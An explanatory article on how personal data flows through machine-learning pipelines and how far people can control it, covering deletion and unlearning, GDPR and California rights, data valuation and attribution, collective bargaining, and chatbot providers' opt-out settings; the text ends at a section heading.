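# Data ownership and user control over personal data in machine learning: technical mechanisms and their feasibility

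## Where a person's data goes in a machine learning pipeline

In machine learning, data ownership and user control concern how far people can decide what happens to their personal data once an organisation uses it to build or run a model. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom lawyers call the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller. Many governments have given data subjects legal rights over their data, and companies also offer settings and request forms. Control is difficult in practice because a machine learning system copies data many times, and part of the data ends up in a form that nobody can look up and delete like a file. This happens along the pipeline, the chain of steps from collecting data through storing, filtering and training to answering users' queries.

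### What training does

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training sets those values. For a language model, the kind behind a chatbot, a training program takes a stretch of text and has the model predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one, which the software represents as a number). The program measures how far the predictions missed, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the miss smaller. In symbols, one step is

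new θ = old θ − η × g

where θ stands for all the parameters, g is the gradient (the direction in which the error on the current batch of text grows fastest) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for batch after batch until the text runs out or the budget does.

Each example therefore changes all the parameters slightly. Every later gradient depends on these changes, so an engineer cannot simply subtract one example's effect afterwards. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, an introduction to research on removing data from models, likens training data to "consumables" that cannot be returned after use. Models still store some examples closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

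Developers usually train models in phases. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of web pages, books and other text to produce a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning then trains this model on a much smaller set of examples that developers choose to shape its behaviour. Some providers include their users' conversations in this smaller set. Liu considers fine-tuning data much easier to remove than pretraining data.

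Answering a query does not change the model's parameters. The software places the user's question in the model's input, along with instructions, earlier messages and any documents it has looked up, and the model computes a reply. If a chatbot refers to something a user typed the day before, it is normally because the provider stored the text and included it in the input. What people type affects the parameters only if the provider later uses it for training.

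### Ana's forum post and Ana's conversation

Ana, a hypothetical person, advertised a bicycle on a public forum some years ago and included her phone number. More recently, she told a chatbot about her health and asked what a diagnosis meant.

The post starts in the forum's database. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, copies the page into an AI developer's raw store, possibly through a public web archive that several developers use. Scripts then strip out menus and adverts, remove low-quality and duplicate pages, and save the rest in new files. They may also mask phone numbers, but a script that looks for the usual formats can miss a number that Ana typed with odd spacing. Next, a tokeniser converts the text into sequences of numbers and saves those in more files. The developer then freezes a version of the dataset, called a training snapshot, to train a particular model,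 and this snapshot contains the post.

During training, the program periodically saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the parameters, in case it crashes. Developers then make fine-tuned and compressed versions of the finished model and train smaller models on its answers. If a developer publishes the parameters, anyone who downloads them has a copy too. Apart from training, a chatbot with web search may use an index that includes the post, and it can fetch the page whenever somebody asks.

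Ana's conversation takes a different route. The provider stores the transcript so that she can return to it. Its servers also write logs, for instance to detect abuse or trace faults, and these may contain parts of the text. Backups contain copies of both. If the chatbot has a memory feature, software writes a short note about her and adds it to the input of later conversations, and that note may well remain after the transcript is deleted. If the provider trains on conversations, it also cleans and tokenises the transcript and uses it in a fine-tuning run.

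Ordinary computing creates still more copies of a person's data. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) mention caches, in-memory data structures and remote processes as well as databases and backups, and note that many of these subsystems have no built-in way to delete a single item. Finding the item can also be difficult, depending on where it is stored.

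| Place | What it can hold of Ana's | How an engineer would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw store | The forum page as the crawler downloaded it | Search for the phone number |
| Logs | Fragments of the conversation | Search by account or time, if the logs record them |
| Backups | Older copies of the transcript, the logs and the page | Restore the backup, then search |
| Cleaned files | The text of the post, and of the conversation if the provider trains on it | Search the text |
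| Tokenised files | The same text as sequences of numbers | Convert the files back to text first |
| Training snapshot | The post, frozen with the rest of the dataset | Search it, if the developer kept it |
| Model checkpoints | A trace in the parameters, possibly the phone number itself | No lookup exists; prompt the model and read the output |
| Models derived from them | Whatever trace carried over | Prompt each model separately |
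| Search index | The post, or a link to it | Query the index |
| Chatbot memory | A note about her health | Open her account |

### Four meanings of "delete my data"

When Ana asks a company to delete her data, she might want any of four results. The company could stop future use by keeping the data out of later training runs and products. It could erase the records by deleting the stored copies in databases, logs, backups, training files and search indexes. It could remove the influence by changing the model so that it is the same, or provably almost the same, as one trained without her data. Or it could suppress the output by making the model or the system around it less likely to produce the data, whether or not the model still holds it. Researchers call influence removal "machine unlearning", and for generative models they also use the term for output suppression. This causes considerable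 confusion, because a company can deliver any one of these results without the other three, as Ana's phone number shows.

If the developer only stops future use, it adds the number to a list that its scripts check before each new training run, so next year's model never trains on the post. But the old snapshot still contains the post, and the model that customers use today can still output the number if it memorised it. The list is also another record of Ana's number.

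If engineers instead erase every stored copy of the post, including backups, the current model's parameters don't change, so it behaves exactly as it did before. If the post is still on the forum, the next crawl will probably collect it again.

In principle, a provider can remove the post's influence by retraining the model from scratch without it. Liu calls the problem trivial on those terms, but retraining is expensive and finding everything to leave out is laborious. He also suggests that providers could collect requests and satisfy them together at the next scheduled retraining, since many retrain regularly anyway. Even after perfect retraining without Ana's post, the raw store may still hold the page for other uses, and a chatbot running on the new model can search the web, open the forum and print her number. If another forum user quoted the number in a reply that nobody thought to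 exclude, the new model has also trained on the number.

Suppressing the output is the result easiest to mistake for deletion. A filter checks each answer for Ana's number and blocks any match, so users of the chatbot stop seeing it, and Ana will conclude that it is gone if she tests the chatbot herself. But the records and the parameters are unchanged, and anyone who runs a copy of the model without the filter gets unfiltered answers. A developer could instead use the model's standing instructions to tell it not to reveal the number, but Liu sees a problem with this when the person is obscure, because the instruction has to describe the information it is supposed to hide, and the model may then leak it.

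### The legal rights

The European right to deletion first took hold in a dispute about a search engine. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, objected that a Google search for his name led to a 1998 newspaper notice connected with his past debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced its judgment in a press release, *An internet search engine operator is responsible for the processing* (2014). The court held that a search engine operator is responsible for the personal data in its results, and that a person can complain about a link directly to the operator, then to the authorities if the operator refuses. People could now have links removed where their privacy outweighed the public's interest in the information. This was a form of output suppression, in the terms above, because the newspaper's page stayed online.

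The court's ruling interpreted a 1995 directive and applied only to search engines. Two years later, the European Union (2016) adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It replaced the directive in May 2018 and, according to Sun and colleagues, extended the right to all controllers. Liu writes that the right was very workable for companies that keep structured data, as Google does with its index of links, but that policymakers in 2014 could not have predicted how hard deep learning would make it to separate one person's data from the rest.

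Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can have a controller erase their personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the controller may no longer need the data for its original purpose, it may have processed the data unlawfully, or the person may have withdrawn consent, leaving no other legal ground for processing. The controller may refuse to the extent that it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, legal claims, or archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair.

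Under Article 7(3), Ana may withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it was, but the controller's earlier lawful processing stays lawful. This right is likely to matter most for her conversation, because Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and explicit consent is one of the exceptions.

The developer never asked Ana for permission to use her forum post, so it would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires no consent but does not apply if her interests or rights outweigh the developer's. Ana could then object under Article 21 for reasons relating to her particular situation. The developer would have to stop using the data unless it showed compelling grounds that override hers, or needed the data for legal claims. A successful objection would also entitle her to have the data erased.

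Whichever right Ana uses, Article 12(3) requires the controller to tell her within one month what it has done, with up to two further months for complex or numerous requests. Under Article 11, a controller that can show it cannot tell which data are hers need not act on an erasure request until she provides information that identifies them. Ana may therefore have to send the developer her phone number to have it deleted. Lawyers also disagree about whether a trained model contains personal data, and therefore whether any of these rights apply to its parameters.

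The EU may soon give developers a firmer legal basis for training on personal data. In October 2026, its member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, their text would expressly allow controllers to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests. Many developers already rely on this basis, though its use for training has been contentious. The amendment is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

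California's right to delete is narrower. According to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, a public guide to the state's main privacy law, residents can ask a business to delete the personal information it collected from them and to tell its service providers to do the same, with several exceptions. The business has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45, according to Margau's *Handling Deletion Requests Under the CCPA*, a guide from a compliance software company. The right covers Ana's conversation because she typed it into the company's own service.

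The right to delete does not cover Ana's forum post, since the developer took it from the forum. SB 923, which the governor signed in September 2026, extends the right to information a business obtained from third parties. California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, welcomed the bill in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The change may still not help Ana delete her phone number. The Attorney General's guide excludes from "personal information" anything that a business reasonably believes the consumer lawfully made available to the general public, and a number she typed into an open forum herself probably fits that description.

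## Owning data and controlling it

Lawyers usually describe ownership as a bundle of rights over a thing, chiefly the rights to use it, to keep others from using it, to sell it and to destroy it. Ana has all four over the bicycle she advertised on the forum, but she has far less control over the phone number in the advert. She can use the number, but so can anyone who read the post. If she sold it to a marketing firm, she and the forum would still have it. She cannot destroy it because other people hold most of the copies.

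Control is narrower than ownership and consists of specific powers over what others do with data, such as seeing what an organisation holds, stopping a particular use or having copies erased. These powers do not depend on ownership. For example, Ana can ask to see her hospital records even though the hospital owns the disks that store them.

Data protection law gives Ana control in this sense, but not title to her data. Her GDPR rights come with conditions and exceptions, whereas an owner could simply refuse to let others use the data. A good reason for leaving title out is that an owner can sell it. If Ana sold the title to her health data for a small sum, she could no longer object when an insurer bought it. She keeps the right to erasure whoever holds the data, because the data is about her.

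People often confuse owning data with controlling it. Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, wrote that the GDPR was shifting "ownership rights" to users. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, more accurately describe the GDPR as a set of individual rights with no mechanism for market exchange.

Control requires provenance, a record of where each item came from and on what terms, and recall, a way to remove the item. Ownership would also require attribution (an estimate of how much each item contributed to a model or an output) and some means of payment. Many pipelines lack adequate provenance. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% omitted licence information, and more than half of the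 licences that did appear were wrong. They want training software to automatically log lineage, meaning which datasets and models derive from which source data. That record would have to cover filtering and training choices, and possibly millions of contributors. Recall is even harder, unless the developer trained the model in separable parts that a contributor can withdraw.

### The case for paying people

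Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, summarized the proposal in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*: "Pay people for information gleaned from them" if it turns out to be valuable. He developed it with the economist Glen Weyl and others in a 2018 paper (Arrieta Ibarra et al.), and Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner extended it in their book *Radical Markets*.

1. People who post, search, click and correct translations produce something that machine learning companies need.
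2. Their contribution accounts for a substantial part of what the companies' products are worth.
3. The companies give only free services in return, because a few large buyers face millions of unorganised sellers, most of whom do not know they are selling anything.
4. This yields worse data and concentrates the gains in a few firms.
5. People should therefore have a claim to payment, and an organisation strong enough to enforce it.

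Few people dispute that data contributes to the value of machine learning, but Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues concede that how much it contributes depends on details nobody had measured. More data on a fixed question soon adds little, but they hoped that additional data would remain valuable because larger datasets let models attempt harder tasks. Weyl put the value of data at about $1,000 a year per social media user, according to BigDATAwire's *Momentum Builds for a 'Data Labor Movement'* (2018).

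There is better evidence of the buyers' power. Economists who randomly varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, found that when a buyer cut pay, the labour supplied fell by a smaller percentage than the pay. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues found an even weaker response in a Microsoft scheme that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points. Buyers like these can hold pay down, although the experiments cannot show what the data would sell for in a competitive market.

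The comparison with labour also does not show that people should own their data. A car worker has a claim to wages and can join a union, but does not own the cars. If all the premises hold, people should get payment and bargaining power. The 2018 paper goes further by treating data as the user's possession, which needs its own argument.

### Where property fits badly

Suppose Ana emails her brother and a colleague about her diagnosis, and both reply. If any of the three may sell the thread, none of them can keep it private, but if all three must agree, each can veto the sale of the others' words. Genomes raise the same problem. Ana shares about half of her variable DNA with her brother, so anyone who buys his genome learns a good deal about hers. Matt Prewitt, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Data Coalitions*, thinks most valuable data concerns other people in this way. He writes that his own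 data is valuable because it predicts things about the people he associates with.

Copying causes a different problem, because someone who sells data keeps the original and creates a rival who can resell it. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that competition therefore pushes the price of information towards the cost of one more copy, which is almost nothing. Buyers cannot judge data without seeing it, and once they have seen it they can keep a copy, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the "verification paradox". Property in copyable things is still possible, as copyright shows, and News Corp's licence to OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years. But News Corp can withhold its archive and afford to sue, whereas Ana's phone number has been on an open page for years, and copyright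 does not protect bare facts.

Individual payments may also be small. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. Split equally among an assumed 100 million contributors, that comes to 60 cents each, before the cost of finding and paying them. This is far below Weyl's estimate but does not refute it, because it covers only one buyer's payment for one site. Lanier himself accepts, in a passage quoted by Pennington (2024), that a payment system might leave out "the billions of people who have made ambient contributions".

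Identifiable works earn more. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report $5,000 a title for HarperCollins books, split equally between publisher and author, and between 30 cents and two euros for an independent music track. But most creators get nothing. Of the 73 publicly disclosed data deals that Jia and colleagues compiled, only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those disclosed the amount, $2,500. Reddit had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it on to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

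### Bargaining together

The main reply to these objections is that people should sell their data as a group. Posner and Weyl accept that one user cannot credibly threaten to withdraw from Facebook or Google. They imagine a data union whose members log in to Facebook through the union's own platform, which could shut off access for a day if the company refused to negotiate. Because the members are also the audience, Facebook would lose both their data and advertising income. Posner and Weyl admit that a data union, like any other union, might abuse its power.

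Organised groups have won money this way. Journalists at Le Monde receive 25% of the newspaper's revenue from its data deal, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union leverage. The journalists already had a common employer and a union, but forum users have neither. Sellers who fix terms together may also breach antitrust rules, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators for a "safe harbor". They want negotiators to bargain over reporting duties and limits on later uses, as well as money.

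Other proposals put an institution between the person and the company. In a data trust, trustees manage data, or people's rights over it, on the members' behalf. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence wanted many trusts with different terms, so that people could choose one and later move to another. Like a credit union, a data cooperative belongs to its members. It pools their data, runs the analysis itself and returns the proceeds to them.

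A few groups govern their data collectively. The TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative despite its name, began when an art gallery closed in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Each studio keeps its own archive, members vote every quarter, and the cooperative redistributes a commission on sales once a year. According to *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), groups like this have settled how to store and license their work but are still negotiating who governs a model trained on it. *Terms of Care* (2026), on data governance by disability communities, notes that participatory methods suit local settings, while AI systems operate globally.

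Selling data as a group reduces competition between sellers and makes small sums worth collecting, but it does less to give each person control. A family could vote on what to do with its genomes, and Ana might be outvoted. A union that licensed the forum's archive, even on excellent terms, would also license her phone number, which is in the archive.

### What one person's data is worth

A union that wins a payment still has to divide it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group earns together. Each contributor receives the average amount they add over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined:

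value of i = average over all orders of [V(those before i, and i) − V(those before i)]

Here V is the performance of a model trained only on that group's data. Suppose a model's accuracy is 50 with no data, 70 with A's data alone, 70 with B's alone and 75 with both.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 5 |
| B, then A | 5 | 20 |
| Average | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The shares add up to 25, which is the whole gain over having no data. If A withdraws, though, accuracy falls only from 75 to 70, because B's data provides most of the same benefit. Researchers call this 5-point drop the leave-one-out value of A's data. If the developer paid by that measure, A and B would each get credit for 5 points and nobody would get credit for the other 15.

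Ghorbani and Zou argue for the Shapley value on grounds of fairness. They require that data that never changes the result gets zero value, that two contributors who always add the same amount get equal value, and that the value of data for a combined task is the sum of its values for the separate tasks. Any rule that meets these conditions must be the Shapley value, up to a constant multiplier.

A contributor's fair share can exceed their bargaining power. The developer would pay at most what 5 points are worth to keep either A or B. Together, A and B can threaten to take away all 25, so they have a reason to form a union. The gap widens as contributors become more alike. If a third person has similar data, so that any two of the three are enough to reach 75, each has a Shapley value of about 8.3, but the developer would lose no points if one of them left. Ana's forum post is in a similar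 position, since a model can learn much the same things from other posts. Even in a toy classifier trained on 35 records, He, Yang and Chang (2025) found in *Beyond Uniform Deletion* that removing a single record usually had a negligible effect. The effect of withdrawals also depends on who leaves. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) found that withdrawals chosen by Shapley value hurt image classifiers more than random withdrawals did.

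These values change with the model, the measure of performance and the rest of the dataset, so a record has no fixed price. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting disease. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the wider dataset, but Nottingham's diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ noticeably in age. A scheme that paid strictly by value would calculate a negative payment for those patients.

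### Valuation and attribution at scale

Computing exact Shapley values means training a model on every possible subset of the data, which for 35 records is about 34 billion models. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders of the records and skip the rest of an order once adding more records barely changes the result. They still train a model at nearly every step, which is infeasible for a large language model. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) divides the methods for such models into faster approximations and scores that require no training. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) reduces the number of contributors by valuing whole data sources, which might let a publisher find out its share but would not let Ana find out hers.

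Most methods that score single documents compare two gradients, one for the training document and one for the model's output, and give the document a high score if the gradients point in similar directions. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that storing these gradients for 10,000 examples would take about 140 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their method keeps only a compressed record from the output layer. It needs up to 112 times less storage than an earlier method and works on a model with 32 billion parameters. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a new attribution library, runs 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest earlier libraries.

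Accuracy is the bigger worry. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. TRAK, a widely used attribution method, found the source document about 90% of the time when only one document stated a fact, but fewer than 10% of the source documents when 50 did. Simple keyword matching did well throughout. The attribution methods had averaged their scores over whole documents when only a few words mattered. Correcting for this raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, though the test documents were far tidier than a web crawl.

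A union could not work out its leverage by adding up its members' scores, either, because summed document scores do not equal a group's effect (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, 2026). A and B's leave-one-out values, for example, sum to 10, but removing both causes a drop of 25. Members also cannot easily check the scores, because gradient methods typically need access to the model's internals (*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, 2025).

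Even an honest independent auditor may not be enough. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books, 15 of which they treated as works whose authors were owed money. They then trained it further on those 15 and made it partly unlearn the five free ones. Text that a model has learned well produces smaller gradients, so the attribution scores shifted towards the free books. The authors' share of each dollar fell from 72 cents to 26 under TRAK, and to 60 under another method, LoGra. The model got worse at predicting the authors' text, but a language model acting as judge matched its output to the right book more often than before. Nobody has shown that this works on a commercial model, but a company would have a financial reason to try it, and each step looks like ordinary development work.

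Developers could make some payments for training data without tracing outputs to particular works. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible scheme with a licence fee for all training data and small extra payments when an output closely resembles a rare creative element in someone's work. The fee is technically simpler than the extra payments, because the developer only has to know whose work it used. Ana could claim a share of the fee only if the forum's archive still linked the post to her.

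## Consent, opt-out and withdrawal

A person's control over their data often depends on what a company may do by default. Opt-in consent requires the company to get the person's agreement before using their data, while an opt-out lets it use the data until the person refuses.

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, given by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, so a company cannot obtain consent through a training setting that is on by default. A company that uses such a setting in Europe needs another legal ground, usually legitimate interests. Users then have only the right to object, which is weaker than the right to withdraw consent because the company can override their reasons. They can turn the setting off without giving reasons, but the company decides how much the setting covers.

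Google uses both opt-out and opt-in controls in its chatbot, Gemini. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with users' chats and information from public sources, but on consent to do so with voice recordings. It therefore trains on chats while the Keep activity setting is on, and on recordings only if the user opts in. If a user talks to Gemini about a diagnosis, Google needs consent to train on the recording, but it can train on the written transcript while Keep activity is on.

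A provider cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to train on health data, because Article 9 of the GDPR does not list them among its exceptions. A provider that trains on chats by default must filter out what users say about their health or find an exception that applies. Filtering is hard because people often mention an illness while asking about something else.

Defaults also differ between customers of the same company. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT learns from individual users' conversations unless they opt out, but from business customers' data only if they opt in. Both defaults use the same mechanism, a stored yes or no, so OpenAI could technically exclude individuals by default too. Including them provides more data, which generally makes these tools more accurate, as the digital rights group EFF acknowledges in *How to Opt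 Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026).

### How a refusal reaches the training data

A typical system carries out a refusal in four steps.

1. The provider's database holds a permission flag for each account, a yes-or-no value that changes when Ana moves the switch.
2. Each conversation goes into storage with her account number, and sometimes with a copy of the flag as it stood that day.
3. When engineers build a training snapshot, a filter reads the flags, skips conversations that lack permission and copies the rest.
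4. The training program reads the snapshot and does not consult the flags again.

If the filter in step 3 reads the account's current flag, an opt-out covers every stored conversation, including those from before the user opted out. If it reads the copy of the flag attached to each conversation, only conversations after the opt-out are covered.

Companies differ in whether opting out of training covers a user's older chats. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that once a user turns training off, the company stops using both their stored and new chats in future training runs. OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 guide to the setting, reports finding no statement about older chats on OpenAI's help pages.

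Engineers could honour some late withdrawals by filtering out withdrawn users' data again just before training starts. They could also give the training program a list of withdrawn accounts, so that it skips any conversations from those accounts that it has not yet reached. Neither measure affects data the model has already trained on. Anthropic does not promise to take these steps, and says that a user's data remains in training that has already started and in finished models.

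Removing names and account numbers from chats hides users' identities from the people who read them, but it can also remove the link needed to find those chats if a user later withdraws consent. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes their copies. Anthropic also stores training chats in a de-identified format, for up to five years according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Since it promises to stop using those chats after an opt-out, it presumably keeps some way to tell whose they are.

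Users cannot see whether the filter works. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, says in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders do not know how companies clean chats before training or what they remove.

### Ana's opt-out, date by date

Suppose Ana uses a chatbot with a setting, on by default, that lets the developer train models on her data. The developer trains model A in the spring and model B in the autumn.

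| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on Ana's data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Ana tells the chatbot about her diagnosis | The chat is available for training |
| 1 April | Engineers freeze the snapshot for model A | The March chat goes in |
| 8 April | Training of model A starts | The chat begins to affect the parameters |
| 20 April | Ana turns the switch off | Her flag changes, but the snapshot and the run do not |
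| 5 May | Ana asks about her treatment | This chat stays out of training |
| 30 June | The developer releases model A | Customers use a model that trained on the March chat |
| 1 September | Engineers freeze the snapshot for model B | The May chat stays out, and the March chat depends on the developer's rule |

Under Anthropic's rule, the March chat stays out of model B. Under a promise that covers only new conversations, the developer could use the chat again in September, more than four months after Ana opted out. Even if she had opted out on 25 March, a week before the snapshot, the developer could have used the chat for model A because it would have predated her opt-out.

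Ana could opt out on 4 April, after the snapshot is built but before training starts. Anthropic makes an exception to opt-outs for training that has "already started", so her chat would stay in if the company counts building the snapshot as part of training. Otherwise the engineers would have to filter the snapshot again.

Ana could better keep the March chat out of training by deleting it before 1 April as well as opting out. Anthropic says it will not train future models on deleted chats. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* tells users to delete chats separately, because turning off training leaves them in the history. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI may still keep a deleted chat if it has already separated the chat from the user's identity, or if security or legal duties require it.

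Legally, too, withdrawing consent affects only later processing, so the April training run stays lawful if Ana's consent was valid. The developer may be processing her data again each time it runs model A, but that depends on whether the model contains personal data, which is disputed.

### Defaults and exceptions at the main chatbot companies

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to Barrett (2026) in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Anthropic instead required users to select a training setting to keep using Claude after 8 October 2025 (Anthropic, *Updates to our consumer terms*).

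The table gives the terms for personal accounts. The Microsoft terms are for the older Copilot app. Microsoft released an updated app with a separate privacy notice on 18 August 2026.

| Company | Training on chats | How long it keeps chats | What an opt-out leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On until the user turns it off | In the history until the user deletes them; temporary chats for up to 30 days | Chats the user rates, and some special-access sessions |
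| Anthropic | According to the user's choice | Up to 5 years for training; otherwise 30 days after deletion | Flagged chats, for safety work; feedback, for 5 years |
| Google | While Keep activity is on | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off | Feedback, and human review for safety |
| Microsoft | On until the user turns it off | 18 months | Human review, general product improvement and advertising |

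Court orders and other legal duties can extend any of these periods.

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the feedback exception lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation. When a user submits feedback to Google, it also collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. Developers need some context to interpret a rating, but the app could ask for permission when the user clicks, or hide the buttons from people who have opted out.

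Opt-outs have safety exceptions because a company can hardly let abusive users exempt themselves from checks. These exceptions can still allow training on user data. Anthropic may use flagged chats to improve the models that detect harmful content, and it keeps those chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI may train on work done in its Trusted Access programs, which support more sensitive tasks, even if the user has opted out. It says this strengthens safeguards against cyber misuse.

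OpenAI's main opt-out switch does not cover all of its products. Voice mode has a separate control. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has one for the additional context it takes from a user's working environment. Opting out through ChatGPT's settings or OpenAI's privacy portal does not change the Codex control.

Users who opt out of training by turning off Keep activity lose Gemini's connection to some apps, including Google Workspace. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reports that a chat then disappears if the user does not return to it within 72 hours. Somebody who wants to keep a long conversation about an illness therefore has to leave the setting on, which also allows training.

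Microsoft's opt-out promise appears to have become narrower. In Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024), the company said opting out would exclude a user's "past, present, and future consumer data" from training. For the older Copilot app, Microsoft now says opting out excludes future conversations. It also says it removes names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data before training, and does not train on conversations from users in six countries, including Brazil and South Korea.

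Meta trains on posts as well as chats. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* reports that in May 2025, after two years of consultation with technology companies, the Irish data protection regulator accepted an opt-out arrangement for Meta's plan to train language models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The arrangement included a clearer notice, a longer notice period and an easier objection form. In 2019, the British and Hamburg authorities had been stricter, requiring an opt-in for the reuse of personal data that a service provider had generated.

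Opting out of training does not protect stored chats from leaks. In late September 2026, Barrett reported that AI agents had leaked ChatGPT users' images and linked the news to advice on keeping chats out of training. If the agents took the images from ordinary chat storage, which keeps them either way, opting out would have made no difference. If they took them from files that OpenAI had prepared for training, opting out would have protected only people who did so before OpenAI built those files.

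### Complaints that ChatGPT's switch turned itself back on

On 9 and 10 September 2026, some Hacker News users complained that they had turned off the ChatGPT setting that allows training on their chats and later found it on again. One said this had happened within a week, and another said it followed a new subscription and an app update. Others, notably in the EU, said the setting had stayed off for months or years. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an anonymous blog post from The AI Downside, collected the reports. An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes "painstaking care" over privacy, but did not explain why the setting might have changed.

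These reports are unverified recollections from people who chose to post. A fault that resets the setting when an app updates or a subscription changes would explain them, and faulty memory would explain some. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI was changing the setting deliberately. OpenAI could settle such disputes by showing each user a dated history of changes to their setting.

A reset would matter even if the user soon noticed it. If Ana's switch came back on for ten days before she turned it off again, OpenAI could still train on whatever she typed during that time, because it promises to exclude only new conversations.

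OpenAI did deny a different complaint that week. The developer Edoardo Contente had argued that having separate opt-outs in the app and the privacy portal made it look as though neither was enough. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said the company respects a refusal in either place. His answer settles the question for ordinary chats, but not for the separate Codex control.

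### How opt-out screens discourage people

Kraczon and Sherman (2026), in *Good Luck Opting Out*, examined opt-out processes at 38 companies for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group. Each worked through every site alone in a clean browser session, stopping just before submitting the request, and then they compared notes. They studied the opt-outs from sale and sharing of personal data that many US states require, rather than settings that control whether personal data is used to train models. Some of the companies offer both.

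| Problem | Companies out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Confusing or misleading wording | Over 20 |
| No clear link from the privacy policy | At least 17 |
| No clear link from the homepage | At least 15 |
| Several forms for a full opt-out | At least 15 |
| No clear statement of the opt-out's limits | At least 14 |
| Login or payment before opting out | At least 11 |
| A privacy form with no option to refuse sale or sharing | 6 |
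| A choice that the company selected in advance | 4 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all lacked a clear homepage link. This comparison is harsh in places because California requires a homepage link only from businesses that sell or share personal information, so a missing link may be harmless at a company that does neither. Kraczon and Sherman also counted Gemini and Llama separately from Google and Meta, and whether wording is confusing is partly subjective.

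A switch in the dating app Bumble is a clear example of a confusing opt-out. It is labelled "Do not sell or share my personal information" and is set to "off" by default, which means that Bumble may sell the data. But the app greys out "off" and shows "on" in black letters on white, so a user glancing at the screen could easily believe that they have already opted out.

Small obstacles can change what people choose. Kraczon and Sherman cite an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which mildly manipulative screens more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, without the backlash that more aggressive screens provoked. The experiment tested sign-ups rather than refusals, but a training setting that is on by default relies on similar inattention.

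Even a well-designed form takes time to fill in, and people have accounts with dozens of companies. Kraczon and Sherman therefore want laws that limit collection to what a service reasonably needs. Under such a law, a provider would have to justify training on Ana's conversation before she had to do anything.

### Refusing on the public web

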